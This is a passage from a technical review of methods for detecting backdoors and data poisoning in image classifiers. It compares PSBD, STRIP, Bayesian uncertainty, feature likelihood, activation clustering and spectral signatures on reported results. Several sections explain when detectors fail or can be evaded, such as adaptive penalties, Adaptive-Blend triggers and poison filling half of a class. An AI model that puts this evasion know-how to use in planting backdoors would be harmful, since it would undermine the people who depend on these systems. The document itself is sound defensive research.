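Li, Chen and colleagues compared PSBD with six other detectors against seven attacks on three data sets. The poison rate was 10%, except for Adaptive-Blend, where it was 1% or 2%. Like STRIP, SCALE-UP relies on stability. It multiplies the pixel values and flags images whose predictions stay the same. CD-L looks for the part of an image that determines its label. Tang and colleagues' SCAn and the two spectral methods search for abnormal patterns in deep features. The table gives average true and false positive rates, in per cent.

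| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 99.4 / 13.6 | 95.5 / 19.2 | 92.9 / 12.1 |
| STRIP | 68.9 / 10.7 | 61.4 / 9.9 | 53.8 / 9.5 |
| SCALE-UP | 89.9 / 24.4 | 45.4 / 33.8 | 72.2 / 25.1 |
| CD-L | 85.5 / 15.7 | 50.3 / 18.5 | 73.4 / 16.7 |
| SCAn | 83.2 / 1.3 | did not finish | did not finish |
| SPECTRE | 92.3 / 40.6 | 55.6 / 48.1 | 53.6 / 49.7 |
| Spectral Signatures | 43.9 / 45.6 | 45.1 / 48.6 | 46.6 / 50.2 |

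PSBD had the highest average true positive rate on every data set, but it was not the best choice for every attack. On CIFAR-10, SCAn found 99.1% of images with a blended trigger and flagged almost no clean ones, while PSBD found all the triggered images but also flagged 13.5% of clean ones. SCAn's average was lower mainly because it found none of the Adaptive-Blend images, while PSBD found 98.2% of them.

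On Tiny ImageNet, PSBD did clearly worse than two other detection methods against ISSBA, an attack that adds a different faint pattern to each image. PSBD found 88.6% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 20.9% of clean ones. CD-L found 97.8% and wrongly flagged 13.7%, while STRIP found 95.4% and wrongly flagged 9.7%. Li, Chen and colleagues suspect PSBD did worse because the poisoned network had learned ordinary image features poorly. Its accuracy on clean images was 45.5%, compared with 61.5% for a network trained without poisoned images.

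Halving the usual poison rate to 5% reduced the average true positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 97.3%. Most of the loss came from the blended trigger, whose true positive rate fell from 100% to 89.9%. The suggested cause is that fewer poisoned images create a weaker path to the target class, which is consistent with the idea that stability depends on how thoroughly the network has learned the trigger.

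Li, Chen and colleagues also simulated an attacker who controls the training and adds a penalty that lowers the PSU of all images, so that clean images look as stable as poisoned ones. PSBD still found at least 96.7% of poisoned images, because its selection rule selected a higher dropout rate. However, the simulated attacker applied the penalty only once every 50 training steps, and applying it more often might evade detection better. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PSBD has little theory behind it and that they did not test it on vision transformers, a newer type of network.

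In *SCR*, a separate group (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested PSBD on CIFAR-10 with 30 clean images per class, or 300 in total, instead of the 2,500 in the original experiments. PSBD found every BadNets image at a poison rate of 1%, with a false positive rate of 11.3%. It found 99.0% of WaNet images and 90.4% of Adaptive-Blend images, but flagged more than a fifth of clean images in both cases. These results largely confirm the original true positive rates, though PSBD wrongly flagged somewhat more clean images than in the original experiments.

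PSBD failed on BAAT, an attack that changes a meaningful attribute of the picture but keeps its correct label. PSBD flagged 0.2% of the poisoned images and 26.4% of the clean ones. Correct labels alone cannot explain the failure, because PSBD flagged 95.8% of the poisoned images in another attack that keeps them. That attack first distorts the pictures to make their natural features less useful, which forces the network to rely on the trigger. BAAT images still contain useful natural features, so the network may learn a weaker response to the trigger.

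### When the signal reverses

PSBD did worse than chance on BAAT, flagging clean images more than a hundred times as often as poisoned ones. The predictions for poisoned images must therefore have been less stable than those for many clean ones.

STRIP has the same problem with WaNet. In CIFAR-10 tests by Li, Chen and colleagues, it flagged 5.0% of poisoned images and 10.1% of clean ones. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 10.5% and 33.2%, respectively, on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was twice the size of its smallest.

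WaNet images are not unstable under every disturbance, though. Lin and colleagues' own detector adds random noise to an image and measures the largest change in any class probability:

$$\Delta P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\max_k\left|\,p_k(x) - p_k(x+\epsilon)\,\right|$$

It treats a small average change as suspicious. On the same data, it found 90.6% of WaNet images and flagged 8.8% of clean ones. PSBD, which disturbs the network instead of the picture, also found nearly all the WaNet images. Perhaps blending in a second picture hides the small edge displacements that make up the trigger, while noise and dropout leave enough of them intact.

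The strength of the disturbance can also reverse the signal. Pu and colleagues trained a network with a BadNets backdoor and measured how much its neurons' outputs changed when they added noise to 1,000 test images. With weak noise, the outputs changed slightly less for triggered images than for clean ones. With noise strong enough to destroy the picture, they changed more for triggered images. Pu and colleagues argue that even a robust trigger stops working once noise destroys it, and that faint blended triggers are fragile to begin with. They recommend noise strong enough to destroy any trigger, and they look for images with unusually large changes, whereas STRIP looks for unusually stable predictions.

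Both findings can be explained by how a disturbance shifts the network's predictions. In the PSBD experiments, heavy dropout shifted them towards the target class. The poisoned images were already assigned to that class, so predictions for clean images changed more. Noise that destroys the picture also destroys the trigger, so triggered images lose the strong activations that set them apart. A prediction is stable only if the evidence for it survives the disturbance or the disturbed network defaults to the same class.

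Clean images also became very stable under noise as Lin and colleagues made the classes more unequal. The threshold on their score fell from around 0.5 for balanced data to about 0.001 when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest. At a ratio of 100, their detector still found every BadNets image, but only 70.3% of WaNet images and 52.2% of ISSBA images. STRIP's true positive rate on BadNets fell from 90.2% at a ratio of 2 to 49.5% at a ratio of 100.

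Lin and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee that their method detects a trigger $\delta$ if

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \ge \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p-\zeta) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar p_t)\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p$ is the probability of the target class for the triggered image, $\bar p_t$ limits how often the noisy image without the trigger gets that class, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The theorem defines $\zeta$ as an upper bound on the triggered image's own score, but in practice the detection threshold is used in its place. This substitution assumes that the score is below the threshold, which a guarantee of detection would have to prove, so the case for stability still rests on experiments.

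Those experiments mostly concern networks trained on many poisoned images. Jin and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the MNIST training set, and Li, Chen and colleagues mainly used rates of 5% and 10%. The Bayesian argument for disagreement is strongest when the trigger is so rare that plausible networks could fail to respond to it, or when the Bayesian network trains only on clean images. Either high or low uncertainty can therefore be a correct warning sign, depending on the network.

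The AUROC shows whether triggered images have unusually high or low uncertainty, but calculating it requires triggered test images. A defender who has never seen the trigger has none, so they must choose in advance which extreme to flag. They could flag both, but each extreme also contains clean images.

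## The direct test of feature likelihood against Bayesian uncertainty

Subedar and colleagues at Intel Labs tested feature likelihood and Bayesian uncertainty against the same backdoors. Feature likelihood did much better, but it had clean images to learn from and the Bayesian network did not. One of the two measures they reported shows little of the difference.

The experiments added a four-pixel pattern to MNIST digits and a 4×4 square to CIFAR-10 photographs, and labelled each poisoned image as the next class. They added these images to the full clean training set at poisoning rates from 10% to 50%. The wording suggests that these rates are shares of the enlarged training set. If so, 10% on CIFAR-10 means about 5,600 poisoned images beside 50,000 clean ones, and at 50% on MNIST, half of all training digits labelled 4 would be 3s with a trigger.

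They compared three ways of scoring an image:

1. The baseline was the output of an ordinary network trained on the poisoned set. They do not define this score, but it is probably softmax confidence.
2. For feature likelihood, they took an ordinary network trained on the same poisoned set and fitted densities to its deep features on half of a clean held-out set. They tested on the other half and on triggered versions of held-out images.
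3. For Bayesian uncertainty, they trained a mean-field network on the poisoned set, starting from the ordinary network's weights, and computed BALD from 40 draws.

They expected triggered images to get higher uncertainty from both of the proposed methods.

### The Bayesian network learned the backdoor

The table shows the percentage of clean images given the correct label and the percentage of triggered images given the attacker's label. The results in the feature-likelihood rows come from assigning each image to the class with the highest likelihood.

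| Data | Images | Classifier | 10% poison | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean | Ordinary | 99.28 | 99.26 | 99.35 | 99.32 | 99.24 |
| MNIST | Clean | Feature likelihood | 99.04 | 98.74 | 98.94 | 99.04 | 98.97 |
| MNIST | Clean | Bayesian | 99.56 | 99.64 | 99.56 | 99.51 | 99.50 |
| MNIST | Triggered | Ordinary | 98.78 | 98.87 | 99.16 | 99.12 | 99.29 |
| MNIST | Triggered | Feature likelihood | 35.54 | 17.55 | 11.87 | 7.32 | 20.54 |
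| MNIST | Triggered | Bayesian | 99.54 | 99.44 | 99.50 | 99.59 | 99.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | Ordinary | 88.36 | 88.23 | 87.39 | 87.87 | 88.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | Feature likelihood | 88.16 | 88.32 | 88.20 | 88.95 | 88.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | Bayesian | 89.48 | 89.63 | 89.80 | 90.00 | 90.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | Triggered | Ordinary | 84.08 | 81.95 | 86.40 | 86.94 | 88.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | Triggered | Feature likelihood | 69.66 | 64.37 | 75.00 | 75.86 | 80.52 |
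| CIFAR-10 | Triggered | Bayesian | 88.30 | 88.96 | 88.82 | 90.02 | 90.05 |

The Bayesian network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of triggered digits and to 88% to 90% of triggered photographs. The rate for photographs is about as high as it could be, because the next-class rule requires the network to recognise the object, and it recognised only about 90% of clean photographs. In all ten settings, the Bayesian network followed the trigger slightly more often than the ordinary network.

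These results contradict Pan and Mishra's claim that Bayesian networks naturally resist data poisoning. A Bayesian network that did not start from backdoored weights might learn the trigger less readily. But Bayesian inference itself offers no protection, because it assumes that the data have not been tampered with, as Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026) point out in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) refuted a similar claim about adversarial images, finding Bayesian networks highly susceptible to them even when trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

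### Two measures that disagree

Subedar and colleagues based their main comparison on the AUPR, in per cent:

| Data | Score | 10% poison | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 83.18 | 81.58 | 68.30 | 54.31 | 53.14 |
| MNIST | Feature likelihood | 99.43 | 99.70 | 99.91 | 99.96 | 99.96 |
| MNIST | Bayesian | 97.47 | 86.24 | 72.90 | 58.46 | 46.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 40.62 | 64.16 | 36.39 | 38.68 | 41.99 |
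| CIFAR-10 | Feature likelihood | 91.87 | 74.58 | 90.94 | 91.81 | 85.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bayesian | 92.24 | 82.03 | 70.95 | 58.89 | 49.22 |

They put the AUROC in an appendix:

| Data | Score | 10% poison | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 83.60 | 83.31 | 73.41 | 57.65 | 51.66 |
| MNIST | Feature likelihood | 99.67 | 99.83 | 99.96 | 99.98 | 99.98 |
| MNIST | Bayesian | 83.22 | 69.94 | 61.91 | 55.75 | 51.55 |
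| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 53.95 | 71.24 | 51.09 | 51.02 | 55.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | Feature likelihood | 95.75 | 85.09 | 95.57 | 95.78 | 91.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bayesian | 58.64 | 55.23 | 53.03 | 50.34 | 50.13 |

On CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, the Bayesian network has a slightly higher AUPR than feature likelihood, but its AUROC is 37 points lower and not far above chance.

Subedar and colleagues conclude from the AUPR that the Bayesian network detects triggers better at low poison rates, and that with more poison it learns the poisoned data too well. But its CIFAR-10 figures of 92.2, 82.0, 71.0, 58.9 and 49.2 are within about 2.2 points of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, the percentages of clean images in the training set. The chance level of the AUPR is the share of positive images, so random guessing would score these same percentages if clean images counted as positive and the test images had the same mix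 as the training images. In that case, the Bayesian network did little better than chance, and most of the decline comes from the falling share of clean images.

This explanation is an inference, because Subedar and colleagues don't say which class was positive or what mix of images they tested on. They name two test sets for the Bayesian network, both made up of triggered images. This must be a mistake, because neither measure can be computed without clean images. Convention doesn't settle which class was positive either. In research on unfamiliar images, for example, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts the abnormal images as positive.

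### What the AUROC implies about the test mix

The two measures together limit what the test mix could have been. Let $A$ be the AUROC and $b$ the share of positive images. For a given $A$, the AUPR is highest when a fraction $A$ of the positive images rank above every negative image and the remaining positives rank below every negative. Precision is then 100% until the detector has found a fraction $A$ of the positives. After that, when it has found a fraction $t$, precision is $bt/(bt+1-b)$. The highest possible AUPR is therefore

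$$A+\int_A^1 \frac{bt}{bt+1-b}\,dt \;=\; 1-r\ln\frac{1+r}{A+r}, \qquad r=\frac{1-b}{b}.$$

The Bayesian network's AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 58.64%. With equal numbers of positive and negative images, the highest AUPR possible at that AUROC is about 77%. The reported AUPR of 92.24% is possible only if at least about 85% of the test images belonged to the positive class, whichever class that was.

A rougher calculation is consistent with the proposed mix. If clean and triggered images have bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, and clean images are the positive class and make up 90% to 50% of the test, then the AUPRs calculated from the five AUROCs are within 1.5 points of the reported ones.

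The ordinary network's row does not fit this explanation. Setting $A$ to zero in the formula gives the AUPR of the worst possible ranking, which is 67% when 85% of the images are positive. The ordinary network's AUPR on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison is below that minimum, at 40.62%. Unless the table contains an error, Subedar and colleagues tested the two networks on different mixes of images or changed the positive class.

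The description of the feature-likelihood test suggests one such mix. If the test included a triggered version of every held-out image but only half of the clean images, a third of its images were clean. Chance AUPR would then be 33%, which fits the CIFAR-10 results for both feature likelihood and the ordinary network. It does not fit the ordinary network's results on MNIST, where AUROC was 51.7% and AUPR was 53.1%, so chance AUPR there was probably about 50%.

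The AUPRs of different methods in this study are therefore not comparable. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests on medical images, avoids part of the problem by reporting the AUPR twice, once with each class as positive.

### Does Bayesian uncertainty work better with less poison?

The AUROC does not depend on the mix, and on MNIST it supports part of the original interpretation. The Bayesian network's AUROC fell from 83.2% to 51.6% as the poison rate rose from 10% to 50%. However, the ordinary network's fell from 83.6% to 51.7% and was higher at every rate, by up to 13 points, so detection at 10% can't have depended on having a distribution over the weights. Perhaps any network that trains on enough triggered digits becomes as confident about them as about clean ones.

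On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian network's AUROC fell from 58.6%, only slightly above chance, to 50.1%. The ordinary network did better at three of the five rates. Subedar and colleagues write that both of their methods beat the ordinary network, but the Bayesian network had a lower AUROC than the ordinary one in eight of the ten settings.

The theoretical case for Bayesian uncertainty relies on the trigger being so rare that plausible networks disagree about it. Even the lowest poisoning rate in this experiment put thousands of triggered images into the training set, so there was little theoretical reason to expect Bayesian uncertainty to work well. It might do better at the much lower rates that can be enough for an attack to succeed, but the experiment did not test them.

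The Bayesian AUROCs are all above 50%, some only slightly, so predictions tended to be more uncertain for triggered images than for clean ones. Li, Chen and colleagues found the opposite for poisoned training images under BadNets with dropout. The labelling rule may partly explain the difference. When every triggered image is assigned to one class, the trigger alone can determine the label. Under the next-class rule, the label also depends on the original digit, so uncertainty between a 3 and an 8 leads to uncertainty between the labels 4 and 9.

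The stable pattern may also be weakly present on MNIST. At poison rates of 40% and 50%, the Bayesian AUPR was 1.5 and 3.5 points below the share of clean images in the test set, although the AUROC was above 50%. If clean images were the positive class, triggered images were overrepresented among the images with the lowest uncertainty. This evidence is weak because it depends on the inferred mix of clean and triggered test images.

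### How feature likelihood can detect an image and still misclassify it

Feature likelihood had an AUROC above 99.6% on MNIST at every poison rate, and between 85.1% and 95.8% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 results show no clear trend across poison rates. Three of the five are within a quarter of a percentage point of each other, and the lowest is at 20% poison, where the ordinary network had its highest AUROC. Subedar and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across repeated runs, so the low result at 20% may be due to chance in one training run.

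The same likelihoods did much worse as a classifier. When each triggered photograph was assigned to its most likely class, the result was the attacker's chosen class in 64% to 81% of cases. Detection can still work well because it depends on how high the top likelihood is, while classification depends only on which class has it.

Suppose clean photographs usually have a log-likelihood between −60 and −40 under their best class, and the detector flags anything below −70. A photograph of a bird with the trigger scores −110 as a bird and −95 as a cat, the attacker's label. The classifier labels it a cat because −95 is the higher score, but the detector flags it because −95 is far below what a real cat would usually score.

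On clean images, picking the class with the highest likelihood is about as accurate as softmax. In one CIFAR-10 network that Ahuja and colleagues tested, it was 90.5% accurate with separate covariances, compared with 89.1% for softmax.

On CIFAR-10, the likelihood classifier gave the attacker's label least often at 20% poison, but detection was also worst at that level, so improvement in one result did not always come with improvement in the other.

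Subedar and colleagues take the lower attack success as a sign that the deep features are resilient to poisoning. This is plausible for MNIST, where only 7% to 36% of triggered digits got the attacker's label, although the results do not show how many of the others got their original label. On CIFAR-10, most triggered photographs were still closest to the attacker's class. A defender could use the likelihood to detect the attack there, but if it replaced the softmax output, most triggered photographs would still get the attacker's label.

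### Only one method had clean images

The large difference in AUROC has two possible causes. Feature likelihood may be the better method, or it may have won because it had a clean reference set. Subedar and colleagues recognise the difference in access but did not test a Bayesian network with clean training data, so two of the four combinations are missing for CIFAR-10:

| Method | Poisoned training set only | With clean reference images |
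|---|---|---|
| Feature likelihood | Not tested | AUROC 85.1–95.8% |
| Bayesian uncertainty | AUROC 50.1–58.6% | Not tested |

Research on detecting unfamiliar images suggests that access to clean data matters a lot. The training set there is normally clean, so uncertainty-based and feature-based methods both have clean data to work from. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Berger, Paschali and colleagues, 2021) tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 with images of house numbers. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 98.4%, compared with 95.6% for Monte Carlo dropout and 96.0% for an ensemble of separately trained networks. On one chest X-ray task, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than both, with 58.0% compared with 69.6% for dropout and 70.4% for the ensemble.

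Feature-based methods show no large, general advantage in other comparisons either. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance was worse than plain softmax confidence at detecting the harder unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 84.2% against 88.0%. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) reports that a feature density can match ensembles in various settings, but it used a special training procedure. None of these studies used backdoors, and a learned trigger may behave differently from an unfamiliar object. Still, their results make it doubtful that the choice of method alone explains a gap of 30 to 45 points.

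### An experiment that would separate the two causes

A fair test would also evaluate feature likelihood without clean data and the Bayesian network with it. The first is easy to do by fitting the densities to the poisoned training set. The second is harder. A network trained from scratch on a few thousand clean images would be a weaker classifier with no backdoor, so it would not be a comparable test of the compromised network. Retraining the compromised network on clean images could remove the backdoor. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) summarises earlier work in which a few epochs on a small clean set were enough to disable a backdoor.

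One solution is to freeze the backdoored network up to its last hidden layer and replace only the final layer with a Bayesian one. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Train several ordinary networks on the same poisoned data, each from different random starting weights.
2. Record their last-layer features for one clean reference set.
3. Fit a density to these features, and train a Bayesian final layer on the same features and their correct labels. Its prior should be centred on zero, since the old final layer may contain part of the backdoor.
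4. Repeat both fits with the poisoned training set in place of the clean reference set.
5. Score the same clean and triggered test images with all four detectors, and compare their AUROCs across the runs.

The test should also vary the size of the reference set, because a density and a Bayesian layer may need different numbers of images. If both methods worked with clean data and failed without it, access to clean data would explain most of the original gap. If the density still did much better with the same clean images, its advantage would come from the method itself.

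The two methods might turn out to be closely related. In Bayesian linear regression on features $z_1,\dots,z_M$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior variance $\lambda$, the uncertainty about the output for a new feature vector $z$ is

$$z^\top\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i z_i^\top+\frac{1}{\lambda}I\right)^{-1}z \;\approx\; \frac{\sigma^2}{M}\,z^\top S^{-1}z, \qquad S=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i z_i^\top,$$

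where the approximation holds if $M$ is large and the reference features vary in every direction. The right-hand side resembles the squared Mahalanobis distance, except that it measures from zero instead of from a class mean. A Bayesian layer trained on clean features would therefore also become uncertain when a trigger pushes an image in a direction that clean images rarely take. A classifier adds a softmax, though, and BALD could still be low if every plausible final layer chose the same class by a wide margin.

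### How far the attacks were from difficult ones

All the attacks in this test used small, fixed patches as triggers and followed the next-class rule, and the attacker did not try to evade either detector. Adaptive-Blend, by contrast, is designed to defeat detectors that use deep features. *BAN* (2024) describes how it divides the trigger into 16 pieces and applies a random half of them to each poisoned image. An AUROC of 96% against a fixed square is weak evidence of how well feature likelihood would work against such an attack.

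The test also covered only screening, in which feature likelihood had to tell clean images from triggered ones. All of these images were held out from training, so the scores do not measure how well it would find poisoned images in the training set.

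## Finding poisoned training images without a clean reference

The direct test estimated feature likelihood from trusted images. A defender who has scraped a training set from the web may have no trusted images, and any average or covariance computed from the scraped set includes the poisoned images.

Several detectors search the suspect training set itself for poisoned images. If an attacker adds a trigger to images from other classes and relabels them as "dog", that class contains both real dogs and triggered images. If the network represents the two groups differently, their features form two clusters, which a defender can look for without trusted images of dogs. It is harder to tell which cluster is poisoned, and most of these methods assume it is the smaller one.

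### How much of the target class is poisoned

Suppose the target class originally makes up a share $q$ of the training set. The attacker relabels a share $p$ of the set, taking every image from other classes. The class then makes up $q+p$ of the set, and the poisoned share of the class is

$$\frac{p}{q+p}.$$

| Original share of the class | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (two equal classes) | 2% | 9% | 17% |
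| 10% (ten equal classes) | 9% | 33% | 50% |
| 1% (a hundred equal classes) | 50% | 83% | 91% |

At the common poison rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, half of the images in the target class are poisoned. With a hundred classes, a rate of 1% produces the same proportion. The next-class rule avoids this concentration by spreading the poisoned images across classes.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for the two clouds directly:

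1. Train a network on the whole suspect set.
2. Record the activations of every training image in the last hidden layer, and sort the images by class.
3. Within each class, reduce the activations to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent of each other.
4. Split the class in two with k-means. This algorithm places two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its images, and repeats.
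5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the last step is to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to do this. The one that requires the least computation is comparing the sizes of the clusters. When 15% of a digit class was poisoned, the clusters held 85% and 15% of the images. Clean digit classes split more evenly, but some split 70 to 30, so a small cluster suggests poisoning but doesn't prove it.

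Another test used the silhouette score, which measures how much closer images lie to their own cluster than to the other one. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less. Most poisoned classes scored higher, but two of the ten scored 0.10 and 0.09.

The most reliable test was to remove a cluster, retrain the network on the remaining images and use it to classify the removed ones. The retrained network mostly assigned clean images their training label and poisoned images the label of the class they came from. Chen and colleagues divided the number of removed images that got their training label by the number that got the most common other label. This ratio was at least 3.5 for clean clusters and at most 0.13 for poisoned ones. The test requires another round of training for each suspect cluster.

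The clustering itself worked almost perfectly on simple attacks. With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned under the next-class rule, it put 99.97% of images in the right group. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the separation comes from what the network has learned.

K-means can separate poisoned from clean images even in a varied class, which it might instead have split by subtype. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and the clusters still separated poison from clean images with 99.9% accuracy. They suggest this is because the network never had to learn to tell a 7 from an 8, but did have to tell both from a 4.

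### Spectral signatures

Two distant clouds stretch a class along the line between them. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this stretching to score individual images. For each class, they subtract the mean feature vector $\bar R$ from every image's features $R(x_i)$ and find the direction $v$ along which the result varies most, the top singular direction. The outlier score is

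$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

The defender supplies an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring images from every class, and retrains the classifier.

The method works only if $v$ points roughly from the clean cloud to the poisoned one. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class and $\Delta$ the difference between the two cloud centres. The covariance of the mixed class is

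$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top .$$

The last term is the spectral signature, extra variance along $\Delta$. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups, up to a small error, if $\varepsilon$ is below one half and $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the variance within either cloud in any direction. The second condition requires the centres to be about 8 standard deviations apart at a poisoned share of 9%, and about 24 apart at 1%. It is a sufficient condition, so smaller distances may be enough in practice.

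In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. They call this 5% and 10%, but it is about 0.5% and 1% of the whole training set. With 500 poisoned images, at most 7 remained after removal in any of the main tests, and the retrained network assigned triggered images to the attacker's label about as rarely as a network trained without poisoned images. With 250, 57 remained in the worst case, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The method failed when applied to raw pixels.

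With a limit of 500, the removal rule wastefully discards 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in all, though accuracy on clean images stayed at 92% to 93%.

### Why the score fails when poison reaches half the class

The score measures distance from the mean of the whole class, and the poisoned images shift that mean. The centre of the clean images lies $\varepsilon\lVert\Delta\rVert$ from the class mean, and the centre of the poisoned images lies $(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert$ from it. If $v$ points exactly along $\Delta$ and the class began with 10% of the data, the squared distances of the two centres, in units of $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, are as follows.

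| Poison rate | Poisoned share of class | Score at clean centre | Score at poisoned centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 33% | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.44 | 0.11 |

When 50% of the images in a class are poisoned, the poisoned and clean images get the same outlier scores, however far apart their features are. Above 50%, the clean images become the outliers and the defender deletes them. The tie fits the comparison by Li, Chen and colleagues, in which spectral signatures flagged poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images about equally often, mostly at a poison rate of 10%.

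K-means can still separate two clusters of equal size, but their sizes no longer indicate which one is poisoned. Retraining may not identify it either. If the defender removes the real dogs, the retrained network will have learned "dog" only from triggered images and will probably give the real dogs other labels, so they would fail the test too.

### A 2026 test on chest X-rays

Tamang (2026) combined the two methods in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* and tested them at several poison rates on CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of small chest X-rays labelled normal or pneumonia. The trigger was a 3×3 white square.

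Tamang replaces each spectral score with its percentile rank within the class, from 0 to 1. Clustering then gives each image a flag of 1 or 0, and an image can get a 1 only if its cluster contains at most 35% of its class. The fused score is the average of the rank and the flag. The table gives means over five training runs, in per cent.

| Data | Poison rate | Poisoned share of target class | Spectral AUROC | Poisoned images found by clustering | Fused AUROC |
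|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16 | 94.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28 | 89.4 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9 | 93.4 | 91.6 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33 | 81.1 | 96.0 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50 | 54.5 | 0.0 | 54.5 |

On the X-rays, the fused score stayed near 100% while the spectral AUROC fell by nine points. The fall looks like a weakening signature, but the percentile ranks account for most of it. Ranking within classes gives every class its own top scorers, including classes without poison. If a share $c$ of the target class is poisoned and the poison outranks every clean image there, the poison fills only the top $c$ of the ranks. Clean images from the other class are spread over all ranks and beat some of it. If $w$ is the share of all clean images that belong to the target class, the highest possible AUROC is

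$$w + (1-w)\left(1-\frac{c}{2}\right).$$

With Tamang's class sizes, this comes to 98.6%, 94.1% and 90.0% for the three X-ray rows. These figures almost exactly match the reported values, so the spectral ranking within the target class was nearly perfect at every rate. The flag corrects the scale by ranking the suspicious class above the other, which is probably why fusion helped so much.

Requiring both methods to agree worked less well. In one X-ray run at 5% poison, clustering alone found all 235 poisoned images without a false alarm. The agreement rule flagged only images in the top tenth of their class, or 145 images in the target class. All 145 were poisoned, but the rule missed the other 90 poisoned images.

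On CIFAR-10 the ceilings are 95.9%, 85.1% and 77.8%, so the result of 54.5% at 10% poison is a real failure. Tamang doesn't explain it, but it is what we would expect from the tie at a poisoned share of one half. Clustering also failed, flagging none of the 50,000 images in any run. Tamang suggests this was probably due to the 35% limit, which poison in a ten-class set exceeds once the poisoning rate is above about 5.4%. It is unknown whether the clusters would have matched the poison without the limit. The attack succeeded on 97.2% of triggered images.

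Clustering also raised false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 data. It flagged no images in three runs but 1,731 and 1,499 in the other two, and Tamang could not explain why. These counts are 35% and 30% of a 5,000-image class, so each could come from a single clean class that split unevenly. Some of Chen and colleagues' clean digit classes split this way.

### SPECTRE: finding rarer poison

Spectral signatures also fail when very few training images are poisoned. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, added 125 images with a one-pixel trigger to a CIFAR-10 class, about 0.25% of the training set. The attack success rate was 63%. Spectral signatures removed only clean images, so the success rate rose to 83% after retraining.

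The direction of greatest variance may not separate poisoned images from clean ones. Suppose the clean features of a class have a variance of 100 in one direction, perhaps because backgrounds differ, and 1 in another. The 125 poisoned images are 2.4% of the class and lie 10 units away in the second direction. They raise its variance from 1 to about 3.4, still far below 100, so the direction of greatest variance is still the first one, in which the poisoned images don't stand out.

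SPECTRE first whitens the features, rescaling them so that clean images vary equally in all directions. In the example, the variance is then 1 in the first direction and 3.4 in the second, so the poison stands out. Whitening requires the covariance of the clean images, which the defender does not have. The ordinary covariance of the mixed class would not work, because it would reduce the variance in the second direction to 1 as well.

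Robust statistics provides an estimate that a minority of bad points cannot distort much. The full procedure is:

1. Project the features of the class onto their top $k$ directions. A robust covariance estimate needs a number of images that grows with the square of the dimension, and 5,000 images are far too few for the 4,096 features that Hayase and colleagues used.
2. Estimate the clean mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ robustly. The algorithm looks for variation too large for a Gaussian with the current covariance, discards the images most responsible, and repeats.
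3. Whiten every image's features $h$ by computing $\tilde h = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\hat\mu)$.
4. Score each image, remove one and a half times the assumed number of poisoned images, and retrain.

The score in step 4 is a compromise. Squared length counts all directions equally and can bury a weak signal. The top direction alone can miss poison that spreads over several. Hayase and colleagues use

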